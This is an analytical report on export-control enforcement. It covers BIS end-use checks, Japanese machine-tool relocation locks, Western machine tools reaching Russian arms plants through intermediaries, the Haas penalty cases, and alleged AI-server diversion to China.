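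The audit of China and Hong Kong, published in June, found that 99 of the 642 verifications in the table above were still open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. The 642 are therefore approved verifications, and officers made fewer visits than that. Most of the remaining 76 had taken place, but specialists had not finished rating them and sending them to a supervisor. Half had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on the Watch List, and had not opened leads for five.

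BIS managers learned about the 99 open cases from the auditors. The case system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to open records one by one to find overdue checks. BIS accepted both recommendations, for routine monitoring and for regular reports to the head of enforcement. It rejected the finding that it had "not taken adequate action" on China, arguing that visits are only one part of enforcement, and it attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General answered that visits are the main way BIS verifies that buyers have not diverted exports.

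### Six percent of licenses, 0.007 percent of exports

The 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong amount to about 0.007 percent of 9.35 million exports, or one for every 14,600. The difference between this figure and the 6 percent in GAO's audit does not show that coverage collapsed, because GAO compared visits with licenses, while the inspector general compared them with all exports, most of which need no license. In three years around 2001, Commerce approved 2,644 licenses for China, whereas exporters now record around two million shipments a year to China and Hong Kong. One license can also cover several shipments.

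BIS objected to the same kind of comparison in the Russia audit. It pointed out that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction, and that some, such as farm produce, don't need national security checks. The objection is fair, because a share of all exports makes the program look tiny even if BIS visits a good part of the shipments that matter. But a share of licenses overstates coverage, because it leaves out goods that exporters shipped without a license by describing them falsely.

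The share of high-risk shipments that BIS checks would be the most useful figure, but nobody has calculated it. The inspector general asked BIS to assess how many of these shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a fixed number would lead staff to rush. That argument is weak because BIS already sets a yearly target for end-use checks.

A share of licenses does make it possible to estimate a buyer's chance of a visit. Suppose BIS picks 6 percent of licenses at random. A buyer with one license has a 94 percent chance of escaping a check, and a buyer with ten has to escape ten times:

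Chance of at least one check = 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.54 = 0.46

A regular customer with ten licenses would thus face about a 46 percent chance of at least one visit, which might well discourage cheating. A 90 percent chance would take 38 licenses. But these are the chances of a visit about any of the buyer's licenses. If the buyer diverts goods under only one of the ten, the chance that BIS picks that license is still 6 percent. Detection also depends on the quality of the visit. If the buyer diverts the goods under all ten licenses but each visit has only an even chance of exposing it, the chance of getting caught falls from 46 percent to about 26 percent.

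### What a favorable rating proves

BIS targets its checks, and good targeting can greatly improve the odds of visiting a risky buyer. Suppose BIS can make six visits for every 100 licenses and sends all six to the 20 riskiest. Each of those 20 licenses then has a 30 percent chance of a visit, and a buyer with ten of them has about a 97 percent chance of at least one. A buyer whose licenses are all among the other 80 has no chance of a visit. Targeting helps only if BIS can recognize risky buyers, and a company that sets out to divert goods will try to look ordinary. A few random visits would provide some protection against that. They would also let BIS estimate how common violations are, which targeted checks cannot do. BIS rated 80 percent of its Russia-related checks favorable, but it had chosen the buyers it checked because they looked suspicious, so the figure is weak evidence about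 other buyers.

Advance notice also weakens a check. Where a visit needs the host government's consent, the buyer is likely to know that officials are coming. A dishonest buyer may then be able to have the item in the right place and in proper use on the day of the visit. Matching the serial number shows that the buyer can produce the item, but not where it was last month or how it will be used next week.

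Suppose, for illustration, that one buyer in ten diverts goods and that honest buyers always pass. If a fifth of diverters pass surprise visits, a buyer with a favorable rating has about a 2 percent chance of being a diverter. If advance notice lets four fifths of them pass, the chance is about 8 percent, even though BIS would record the same rating.

How easily a buyer could stage a display depends on the item. A large machine tool is hard to move and may have half-finished parts around it. Small goods are much harder to account for. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras for sales demonstrations, and found that all but one were out in the field. According to GAO, they took the company's word for the rest and rated the check favorable.

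## Japanese machine tools that lock when moved

An end-use check can establish where a machine tool is only on the day of the visit. Several Japanese makers fit their machines with a relocation detector, which also works between visits. When it senses that the machine has been moved, it stops the machine from working until the maker unlocks it. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a notice to owners from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), includes the wording of a plaque for such machines, which warns that the system prohibits operation "when a vibration beyond regulation is applied or when the machine is relocated".

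### From sensor to unlock code

Japanese makers publish little about what is inside the device. The clearest account is a specification from two Taiwanese research institutes, *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), though Japanese devices may differ in detail.

In the hardware version, a sensor with backup power keeps recording when the machine is off, as it is during shipping. The sensor holds 30 days of motion data, including acceleration, tilt and altitude, which the system uses to calculate how far the machine has traveled. If the machine moves beyond a set distance, the sensor signals software in the controller, which locks either the operating screen or "cycle start", the command that begins a cut.

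To restart the machine, a technician from the maker or its dealer takes a laptop to it and connects the laptop to the controller and the internet. A reviewer at the maker logs in remotely and checks the laptop's position on a map, the machine's location and the distance it has moved. If everything is in order, the reviewer unlocks the machine and records the new site as its position.

A second version uses only software and does not detect movement. Three to six months after the machine leaves the factory, its controller displays a QR code. The owner scans it with a phone and fills in a form, and the maker's website checks the phone's location. If the owner passes, the website issues an unlock code. The machine locks if nobody enters the code within seven days. Because the phone's location does not prove where the machine is, the specification calls for the maker's staff, or someone the maker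 trusts, to enter the code at the machine in person.

In the hardware version, the sensor detects the move and the controller disables the machine, both without an outside connection. The system is much weaker at reporting the move. No published description mentions an alarm that alerts the maker when the machine moves. The maker finds out when the owner asks for a code. If the owner never asks, the machine stays locked, but the maker may not know it has been moved.

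### Citizen, Mazak and DMG Mori

The lathe maker Citizen builds a motion detector into all of its new machines as a standard, permanent device, according to a statement by its American distributor. I found the statement reposted on a junk web page titled *Miyano Jnc60 Repair Manual*. The repost explains that the detector is meant to ensure that any relocation of the machine complies with export laws, and that Citizen began fitting it because Japan has export controls similar to the American ones.

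Mazak's decision is better documented. Brian Papke, president of its American company, announced on December 5, 2007 that Yamazaki Mazak had begun fitting movement detectors to every machine it made, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007). The owner has to enter a passcode from Mazak at installation and a new one after every move, and cannot reuse old codes. Even a move across the shop floor trips the detector, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*.

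IndustryWeek was probably wrong to call this the first use of the technology to prevent export violations. MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), had already praised some toolmakers nine months earlier for introducing devices that detect relocation (*厳正な輸出管理の実施について*, 2007).

DMG MORI's *Export Control*, an undated company page, describes GPS-based devices on all of the company's machines. Before anyone can unlock a machine, export control staff register the coordinates of the site where it is supposed to go and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading beside the machine, which must match the registered coordinates. Sending an employee is expensive, but the maker does not have to rely on the owner to report where the machine is. The Mazak announcement does not describe what the company checks before it issues a code.

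The American maker Haas leaves more of this work to the owner. After a "Machine Moved" alarm, the owner uses a phone app to submit a location and photographs of the front of the building, the machine and its serial number plate. Haas typically takes one business day to review them. If something looks wrong, its export compliance team asks for more information.

### What the ministry requires

METI encouraged the use of detectors on exported machine tools in 2007, rewarded it from 2009, and made it compulsory for one kind of sale in 2014. Japan does not seem to have a general rule requiring a detector on every machine tool exported.

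The reward was a change to the written assurance that a buyer gives when an exporter applies for a license. Normally the buyer had to promise to get consent before moving the machine, even within the same country. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), which replaced a narrower notice from November 2009, removed that duty for machines with a detector if the owner and user stayed the same.

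In return, the maker had to guarantee in writing that the device would reliably disable the machine if it left the floor where it was first installed, even if it only moved upstairs or to another building on the same site. An altitude reading like the one in the Taiwanese design would help detect a move upstairs, because the machine's position on a map hardly changes. The maker also had to keep control of the passwords. When an owner asked for one, the maker had to get the exporter's consent, and the exporter had to check that the owner was keeping another of the promises in the assurance. This private check before the machine was restarted replaced some of the official consent required before a move.

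Detectors are compulsory for some stock sales, in which a dealer buys a machine before finding a customer for it. On March 17, 2014, METI began requiring detectors on controlled machines sold this way to a group of destinations that included China, India and much of Southeast Asia. METI did so because buyers of stock machines kept breaking their assurances, according to *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter from the machine tool committee of Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC).

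CISTEC accepted the condition for China and India, where the condition had made stock sales possible. But it asked METI to drop the condition for Taiwan and six Southeast Asian countries, where dealers could previously stock these machines without a detector. It is unclear whether METI agreed or whether the condition still applies.

### Why makers accepted the cost

Makers that fitted every machine went well beyond these rules. In *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, an American Machinist editorial, Vernyi reported that Papke acknowledged Mazak might lose some business and buyers might worry about resale value. Vernyi attributed the decision to the personal convictions of the company's president, Tomohisa Yamazaki, but also expected it to benefit Mazak as competitors followed.

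Toolmakers also had self-interested reasons to fit the locks. A maker that could show METI a lock on every machine was in a better position if one turned up in the wrong country. The Toshiba case had shown how much a violation could harm a company, and enforcement was tightening again. METI carried out 116 on-site inspections in 2006, some of which led it to cancel licenses or order improvements. In June 2007 Mitutoyo, which makes precision measuring devices, was fined about $350,000 and banned from exporting certain products for three years, and four of its former executives received prison sentences. Mazak made its announcement six months later.

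The detector cost some makers more than others. In a CISTEC survey, some members said a detector would leave a small lathe unable to compete on price. Because only certain people may enter the password, a company without a service network abroad had to send someone from Japan. CISTEC also complained that Japanese makers already carried a heavier burden after export than their American and European competitors. These objections come from an industry asking for relief, and the letter gives no prices. But they may help explain why large makers with service staff in many countries found the device easier to accept than small ones did.

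### The maker as gatekeeper

Buyers of controlled Japanese machines sign one of three documents, which JMTBA's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) sets out:

| Document | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|
| Statement of Assurance | Consult the supplier before exporting the machine |
| Letter of Assurance | Consult the supplier before moving, reselling or exporting it |
| End-Use Certificate | Consult the supplier before exporting it; on resale, explain the commitments to the next buyer and obtain a certificate from that buyer |

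The Letter of Assurance is an older form, but many are still in force. CISTEC complained in *誓約書見直しに関する見解と質問への回答等* (2015) that owners who had signed under the rules before fiscal year 2012 still needed prior consent to move or resell a machine. An owner can therefore have different duties for two identical machines in the same workshop.

If an owner breaks an assurance, METI may turn down its purchase of another Japanese machine, and the owner may lose service on other machines that were not involved in the breach. METI may also ask the Japanese exporter to stop doing business with a dealer whose customer is at fault, according to JMTBA's *For local subsidiaries and local trading companies* (2024). JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) asks dealers to find out where a machine is going and what it will be used for there, and not to move or resell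 it until the exporter has decided. The association also wants to hear about bankruptcies, mergers, scrapping and disaster evacuations, since each can change who has a machine or where it is without an ordinary sale.

A later owner of a machine may never have seen the written promises that bind the original signer, but still needs the code to unlock the machine after a move. According to Komatsu's *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines*, the new owner of a used NTC machine registers a name and location, and the company then offers services that include the relocation password, spare parts and repairs. Sellers also tell buyers about the lock. Machineseeker's *Used Mazak Super Quick Turn 200 X 500 for sale*, a listing for a 12-ton lathe built in 2014, notes that Mazak must unlock the machine when the buyer puts it back into service.

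This gives the maker some control over a machine it no longer owns. The maker has its own commercial interests, since a used machine competes with new ones but its new owner may become a service customer. In *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, Moody repeats a claim that makers also use the technology to help repossess machines from customers who fall behind on lease payments. He also repeats a claim that the US government requires the locks, but names no rule.

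### Evidence of effect

Vernyi imagines a dealer offering the owner of a legitimate workshop in Eastern Europe 25 percent over the price for a new machine, no questions asked. If the machine had a detector, it would not run when it reached the dealer's client in Iran, so the dealer would probably never make the offer. If detectors work mainly by deterring sales like this one, there is no record of most of their effect.

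The existing records concern broken assurances. In October 2021, JMTBA and CISTEC acknowledged to METI in *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches. They gave no numbers, and the statement is hard to interpret. Even a harmless move to another factory in the same town breaches a Letter of Assurance if the owner doesn't ask first. Detectors may also make breaches more likely to be discovered, because an owner who has moved a machine has to call the maker to restart it, while someone who moves equipment without a detector can stay quiet.

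JMTBA and CISTEC wanted METI to stop counting a move as a breach if the detector had locked the machine. The exporter would submit three photographs, showing the whole machine, the lock message on its display and the serial number, and METI would treat the case as an ordinary request for consent. They argued that a machine that cannot cut metal poses no security risk. That is true while the lock holds, but the photographs would show only that the machine was locked on the day they were taken. The proposal might have encouraged owners to report moves, but it would also have reduced the number of recorded breaches even though the machines had still been moved.

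The request suggests that detectors have locked machines that owners moved without permission, since there would otherwise have been little reason to make it. It also shows that the lock does not prevent a machine from leaving. It is unclear whether METI agreed to the request. In February 2025 the association still covered breaches, and efforts to reduce them, in beginners' courses attended by 540 people, according to JMTBA's *工作機械の輸出管理講習会* (2025).

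Neither METI nor the makers appear to publish how many machines have a detector, how many have locked, or how often a maker has refused to unlock one. Documented cases of detector-equipped machines running at forbidden sites are also hard to find, although the machine tools found in Russia since 2022 are an obvious place to look.

False alarms are also undocumented. Some must occur if a strong enough vibration can trip the lock, and a device that needs to detect a move to the next floor has to be fairly sensitive. Haas can issue a code that turns its motion sensor off for five days, which should at least prevent alarms during planned moves.

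Most public information about the burden on lawful owners is anecdotal. Moody describes a forum post by someone who owned a Mori Seiki mill outright, but whose mill would shut down if moved and stay off until the maker sent a code. In a forum discussion of Boing Boing's *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill*, a commenter relays a complaint from a company with eight machining centers, which the support line told would have to wait a month for them to be unlocked. This account is secondhand and may describe an unusual case. But for a workshop that depends on its machines, waiting a month instead of Haas's one business day could decide whether it buys from that maker again.

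A machine that makes weapons parts where it was first installed doesn't trigger the detector. The association therefore asks dealers who visit a customer on other business to check whether the machine is still there, whether anyone has altered it, whether the customer is using it for military purposes, and whether another company in the same building does military work.

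## Machine tools reaching Russia since 2022

Many of the foreign machine tools in Russian arms plants were already there when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so relocation detectors would not have stopped them. By October 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had identified nearly 1,400 Western machine tools at more than 160 Russian arms plants. *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), an article by the Ukrainian watchdog group StateWatch, estimates that over 80 percent of them arrived before the invasion, based on the dates of factory videos, leasing contracts and procurement papers. About half came from Germany.

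Western governments therefore had to restrict parts and service for old machines as well as block new ones, and they acted at different times. *War Machine* (2024), a study of Russian trade by the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, dates Japan's restrictions to March 18, 2022, Taiwan's tighter rules to January 4, 2023, and South Korea's to April 28, 2023. The exporter of a Korean machine that reached Moscow in March 2023 may not have broken Korean law. The rules also differ in scope. The European Union bars most numerically controlled (CNC) machines from Russia, while the international control lists cover only the more precise ones.

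### Counting the machines and finding their users

The most quoted totals come from an analysis of customs data by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a think tank. Russia bought more than 22,000 machines, components and consumables worth $18.2 billion between January 2023 and July 2024, according to *Europe and China have sold Russia US$18 billion worth of machines* (Kryzhnyi, 2025). China made 62 percent of them, Taiwan 8.9 percent and South Korea 5.5 percent.

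Machine tools themselves made up only a little over $4 billion of the $18.2 billion total, according to *Russia imported over 22,000 foreign-made CNC machines & components in 2023-2024* (Moiseienko, 2025). That is about $2.5 billion a year, close to the roughly $2.3 billion implied by 2024 figures that UNITED24 Media took from the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The $18.2 billion total is harder to interpret because more than three quarters of it is components and consumables.

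Customs records name the importer, which is usually a dealer, so investigators need other evidence to identify the factory that received the machine. C4ADS took the tax numbers of companies that had imported machines and looked them up in public procurement records to find the ones that sold to the arms industry. It also searched news broadcasts and promotional films for recognizable machines on factory floors, then traced how they had arrived. In one film, a model number was legible on what looks like a Taiwanese machine cutting fins for mortar rounds. Swissinfo's *Swiss manufacturing ‘contributes to Russian war machine’* reports that Swiss public television used the same approach to find machines from the Swiss company GF making AK-12 rifles.

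Each kind of evidence is incomplete. According to the Kyiv Post, the Economic Security Council found that at least 190 of 210 importers had worked with defense enterprises, but a dealer that supplies an arms maker may also supply car plants. A film shows that a machine is in a factory, but not when it arrived. C4ADS notes that its method cannot detect smuggled machines, since smugglers do not declare them.

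### Used machines through Hong Kong, China and Turkey

C4ADS's most complete case combines both kinds of evidence. Between the invasion and November 2023, a Moscow dealer called SFT and its affiliates imported at least 259 shipments of machines made by DN Solutions, a South Korean toolmaker formerly named Doosan Machine Tools. Silver Technology, a Hong Kong company, sent them. Used machines made up 242 of the shipments, and from late October 2022 Silver Technology sent almost only used machines, which suggests that it could no longer get new ones. At least 52 shipments went directly from South Korea to Russia after the Korean restrictions took effect.

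SFT completed 192 transactions with two related companies that make the Lancet attack drone. In July 2023 a Russian television crew toured the drone factory, and C4ADS recognized what appear to be Doosan machines behind the presenter. No invoice ties a particular machine to the factory, so that link is a strong inference. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* reports that the brand was still on sale in 2026, when a company called DN RUS offered DN Solutions equipment at Moscow's main machine tool fair.

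Japan's restrictions changed who shipped Tsugami lathes to Russia. Before March 18, 2022, a Japanese trading company sent 74 percent of the Tsugami products that the Moscow dealer AMG imported. By the end of 2023, more than 80 percent came from a reseller of used machines in Shenzhen and a company in the United Arab Emirates. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* cites an expert associated with Tsugami, who estimated that more than 100,000 of the 200,000 machines the company had delivered worldwide went to Chinese firms. Resellers in China therefore have many machines to draw on. The Shenzhen reseller advertised a lathe built in 2001, six years before Mazak began fitting relocation detectors.

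Turkey was the other main route. In June 2023, a Turkish company bought a used five-axis machining center, made by the German toolmaker Hermle, from a German packaging machinery firm for €124,500 (about $135,000). A week later, an affiliated company exported a five-axis machine of similar weight to a Moscow buyer, though Turkish records gave the destination as Kazakhstan. In July, the Moscow buyer declared a Hermle five-axis machine at about $673,000. If all three records concern the same machine, its price rose fivefold in under three weeks, but the recorded weights differ by up to 6 percent, so the records may describe different machines.

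Findings published in 2026 follow the same pattern:

- Yurchenko and Bodrero (2026), in *EU Citizen's Company Sent Sanctioned Equipment to Russian Defense Firms*, traced over $5 million of European metalworking machinery through a Turkish company in 2023 and 2024. It went to two plants that make alloys for combat aircraft and cruise missiles.
- Reporters for VSquare approached a Turkish intermediary about moving a Polish-made machine to Russia, and concluded that getting around the sanctions was simple.
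- The Serbian toolmaker Grindex exported about €27.5 million of machines to Russia after the invasion, and intermediaries passed them to arms makers, according to BlackSeaNews (2026).

On April 23, 2026, the EU banned all exports of numerically controlled machines to Kyrgyzstan, the first use of a power it had held since June 2023, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The EU cited Kyrgyzstan's "systematic and persistent failure" to stop such machines from reaching Russia, according to Kharon, a sanctions research firm. In China, Turkey and the Emirates, which handle much more of this trade in C4ADS's cases, the same sanctions package restricted individual companies instead, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A dealer can replace a listed company with a new one far more easily than find a new transit country.

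### The Haas settlements

Haas Automation of California sells and services its machines mostly through regional distributors. Abamet Management was its distributor for Russia and Belarus from 2002 until March 3, 2022, when Haas ended the contract, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine. On January 17, 2025, Haas settled two U.S. cases about what its distributors had supplied. OFAC (2025), a notice from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, concerns Russian companies under sanctions that bar Americans from providing them with any goods or services. BIS's *Order Relating to Haas Automation, Inc* concerns companies on the Entity List, most of them Chinese.

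| | OFAC case | BIS case |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Eight Russian companies | Two Russian and six Chinese organizations |
| What Haas supplied | One machine, 13 orders of spare parts and seven unlock codes | 41 sales of spare parts |
| Dates | December 2019 to March 2022 | April 2019 to March 2024 |
| Value | About $98,096 | About $29,254 |
| Penalty | $1,044,781 | $1.5 million and two outside audits |

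Haas used the unlock codes to make sure that customers who bought on installments kept paying, not to control exports. If a payment was overdue, the machine shut itself down until someone entered a code of four to six characters. A customer who had paid in full received a code that let the machine run indefinitely. Abamet obtained five of the seven codes through Haas's ordering website, and Haas employees provided the other two. OFAC found that the machines would eventually have stopped without the codes.

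OFAC treated these codes much more severely than the parts. It classed the machine and the seven codes as "egregious" violations, which together accounted for $2.9 million of the starting penalty. The 13 parts orders added $40,000. OFAC then reduced the total by 65 percent, partly because the company had cooperated and set up a new compliance program.

OFAC mainly faulted Haas for a lack of care. The company screened customers against the government's lists when it first sold them a machine or learned that their name had changed, but not always when they ordered parts. It had not looked far enough into who owned seven of the eight Russian customers. The eighth was itself on the sanctions list for supplying the Russian Navy, and Haas had not screened it again before selling it parts. The Chinese sales look worse. Beihang University had been on the Entity List for ten years when Haas shipped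 it a machine in 2011, and Haas made three sales of parts after it knew that BIS was looking into its compliance.

Nearly all of the Russian transactions predate the invasion, so the case is poor evidence of how the 2022 controls worked. But Abamet obtained its last unlock code on March 22, 2022, 19 days after Haas had dropped it as a distributor, and its shipping agent kept filing inaccurate export declarations until late May. These had wrong or missing entries for the goods, the parties and the license authority. Haas was liable for the declarations because it had never obtained Abamet's written agreement to take on that responsibility.

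The combined penalty of $2.54 million was about 20 times the value of everything Haas had supplied. But the value of the goods is a poor measure of the harm. BIS described gearboxes and battery kits that were too ordinary for the control list but kept far more expensive machines in service.

### Parts, repairs and software

Haas could have stopped some of those machines by withholding a code, but only while the customer still owed money. Other makers had less power over machines they had already sold. DMG Mori, the German-Japanese group whose machines are found most often in Russian arms plants, has fitted a relocation sensor to every new machine since January 1, 2024. It told journalists that it cannot track older ones, according to Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia’s Defense Industry*. C4ADS saw the continuing trade in used machines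 as a sign that many makers do not install such locks.

DMG Mori also lost control of its own Russian operations. An internal investigation found that former employees of three Russian entities had sold 122 units of equipment without management's approval. In February 2024 President Putin transferred the company's factory in Ulyanovsk to the state. StateWatch found that the factory was working for the arms industry again within months, and that by autumn 2025 it was reportedly exhibiting copies of two DMG Mori models.

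Cutting tools wear out and need constant replacement, which should give their makers more influence. The German toolmaker Gühring announced in May 2022 that it was leaving Russia. Over the following 14 months, its former Moscow subsidiary received at least 979 shipments of Gühring products from a group of Turkish companies. Gühring told C4ADS that Russia would not let it sell the subsidiary and that it no longer had any influence there.

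C4ADS suggests that disrupted supplies may have caused this subsidiary to miss deliveries to a missile launcher factory, which sued it in December 2023. The dates do not fit this explanation well, because the deliveries were due by June 5 and the Turkish shipments continued until mid-August. After that, the subsidiary bought Gühring tools from Chinese companies.

Maintenance of Western machines in Russia also continued. Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, used a leaked company document to identify the customers of Galika-Service, the Russian arm of a Swiss machinery dealer. Between 2024 and late 2025, Galika-Service had maintenance contracts with 87 Russian companies, 51 of them in the defense sector. The largest customer was the Kalashnikov arms group, with contracts worth nearly $800,000. The contracts with all 87 companies were worth less than $3 million in total, little more than the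 price of three new Hermle machining centers in Russia. Maintenance costs so little compared with the machines that Russian factories can afford to pay smugglers' prices for parts.

*Block Western CNCs, then Russia’s arsenal fails*, an appeal by the campaign coalition B4Ukraine, asks makers to stop all servicing and software updates for machines in Russia. Withholding updates would probably matter little until a controller failed or a factory needed a new function.

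Some evidence suggests that losing official support hurt Russian arms makers. Kalashnikov reported problems with supply, maintenance and servicing in 2022. Militarnyi's *Leak of Secret Russian Defense Industry Documents* describes an audit at OKBM, which makes parts for the Su-57 fighter and a planned bomber. The audit linked delays in aircraft programs to a shortage of machine tools after foreign makers withdrew. Neither case includes a figure for lost weapons production. But C4ADS wrote in 2024 that the arms industry as a whole seemed to be running "at full throttle".

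### The shift to Chinese machines

Before February 2022, China supplied 20 percent of Russia's imported machine tools. Its share rose to 62 percent by the end of 2022 and 71 percent in 2024, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine. A study by the Economic Security Council, summarized in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*, puts the share at 80 to 90 percent for 2023 and 2024. The higher figure may include Japanese and Korean machines that Chinese dealers resold. German machines, once 15 to 20 percent of the market, have nearly disappeared from official imports.

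Arms makers took part in this shift. Ukrainian military intelligence found that Uralvagonzavod, Russia's largest tank manufacturer, bought Chinese machines in 2023 and 2024. According to UATV's *Ukrainian Intelligence Published Data on Foreign Equipment at Russian Military Factories*, the agency also reported that Chinese machines carry controllers from Germany's Siemens and Heidenhain and Japan's Fanuc. UNITED24 Media's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* argues that these companies can lawfully sell controllers to thousands of Chinese toolmakers and have shown little willingness to cut back. The controllers can then enter Russia inside Chinese machines.

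Machine tools were still reaching Russia in 2026. At that year's Moscow fair, the Chinese company Ningbo Blin displayed a machine with a Fanuc controller, although the EU had sanctioned the company two years earlier. It is unclear when Fanuc made the controller or how Ningbo Blin got it. Internal documents obtained by Die Zeit show that the German-Chinese company Priminer supplied Russian arms makers after the invasion, and that many of its machines had Siemens controllers (The Insider, *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions*, 2026). On October 26, Ukrainian intelligence listed 30 more foreign items at Russian arms plants. Seventeen came from outside China, and the Chinese machines among the rest relied on European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts (Vivdych, *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries*,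 2026).

The evidence on how good the Chinese machines are is mostly expert opinion. Specialists told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that China had not become an alternative source of technologically advanced machine tools. Others put Chinese industrial robots, which are a different product, two to three generations behind European and Japanese ones. C4ADS had collected both opinions by 2024. Russian buyers' choices may be better evidence. They bought used Korean and Japanese machines when new Chinese ones were available, and OKBM's documents mention Taiwanese and Serbian machines for its aircraft parts. But the United States assessed that Russia was already making ballistic missiles with Chinese machine tools. The Chinese machines seem to be good enough for many weapons and to lag most noticeably in demanding work such as aircraft parts.

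Russia's dependence on Chinese machine tools leaves it vulnerable if China restricts exports. OSINTukraine (2025), a blog, reposted an article in which a Russian supplier of Chinese machines took new Chinese export restrictions as a sign that Beijing wanted to reduce its exposure to sanctions. This is thin evidence, and the 2026 findings contain no sign that the trade stopped.

### Did the controls work?

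Those who think the controls hurt Russia point to price and quality. Russia often pays nearly 90 percent more than before the war for goods such as machine tools, according to Bloomberg reporting in the Times of Oman article *Chinese technology enables Russia to sustain and expand its defence production*. Boulègue (2025), in *Russia’s struggle to modernize its military industry*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that sanctions and the war have caused "innovation stagnation" in the arms industry.

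Others argue that the controls mainly redirected the trade. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's machine tool industry has exhibited substantial growth despite sanctions* calls the technology sanctions largely a failure because Russian technology imports had fallen only 2 percent below their prewar value. According to a report summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, imports of numerically controlled machines rose by 33 percent in the first ten months of 2023 compared with 2022, though supply disruptions made 2022 a low base for comparison.

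These two sets of figures are compatible. If every price had risen by 90 percent, spending 98 percent of the old amount would buy only about half as many goods:

0.98 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.52

The true loss must be smaller, because the 90 percent applies to hard-to-get goods, while the 2 percent covers technology imports of all kinds. But Russia can receive less even when its import bill barely changes, and the bill doesn't show whether a used lathe has replaced a new one.

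Domestic production has filled little of the gap so far. Aris (2026), in *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions*, describes a rapid expansion, and Russian output roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, to 11,360 machines. That was only 1.7 percent of the 693,000 machine tools that Russian companies bought in 2024, but the percentage is misleading. The average import cost about $3,300, so most of those purchases must have been simple tools. Kalashnikov's plans are more relevant to arms production. It aimed to make 100 machines in 2022 and 160 in 2023, and expected to double its output in 2024. Even at 320 machines a year, it would need more than four years to match the 1,400 Western machines that Ukraine has identified, and that count includes only machines that appeared in footage or paperwork.

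On balance, the controls made machine tools more expensive for Russia and pushed it toward used and Chinese ones, which probably slowed its most demanding aircraft work. But machine tools still reached the factories that make its missiles, drones and tanks.

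## How AI chips are diverted and how the rules are enforced now

Dealers in third countries kept machine tools moving to Russia, and intermediaries do the same for AI chips going to China. But many of the chip sales in these diversion cases needed no export license. Sellers have usually not needed one to ship AI chips to a company in Taiwan or Thailand, so officials may first hear of the buyer after the chips have gone. By contrast, anyone selling a five-axis milling machine to China has to apply for a license, which lets officials check the buyer and attach conditions.

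### From designer to data center

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them. Feldgoise told Tavenner that this makes it much harder for American law enforcement to notice diversion or intervene. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers, which may change hands several times before they reach a data center.

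Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists 12 alleged smuggling cases from indictments and press reports. Prosecutors and journalists have found signs of diversion at nearly every stage after manufacture:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Server maker | Prosecutors say insiders at Supermicro sold servers to a front for buyers in China |
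| Buyer in the United States | A Houston company bought chips for customers in China and Hong Kong |
| Warehouse | Workers in New Jersey replaced Nvidia's labels before export |
| Data center operator | Megaspeed of Singapore imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia later counted at its sites |
| Seller in China | Reporters found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips |

A Chinese-owned company in the United States can buy chips there without an export license, because a sale inside the country is not an export. CBS News found that some of these companies had then leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

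### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The largest prosecution involves about $2.5 billion of servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it stated in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

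The declared user was a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors have not named. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Many of the servers went from American assembly plants to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, servers worth at least $510 million took this route, about a fifth of everything the company bought in two years.

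Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they held shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases meant to show that the customer had enough data center space for its servers.

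Asking about space was a good idea. The Defense Intelligence Agency had asked a similar question about McDonnell Douglas's Chinese customer, whose order seemed too big for the work it had planned. A buyer with billions of dollars' worth of servers needs a lot of floor space and electricity, which are hard to fake. But a lease is only a document, so someone would have had to visit the data center to check.

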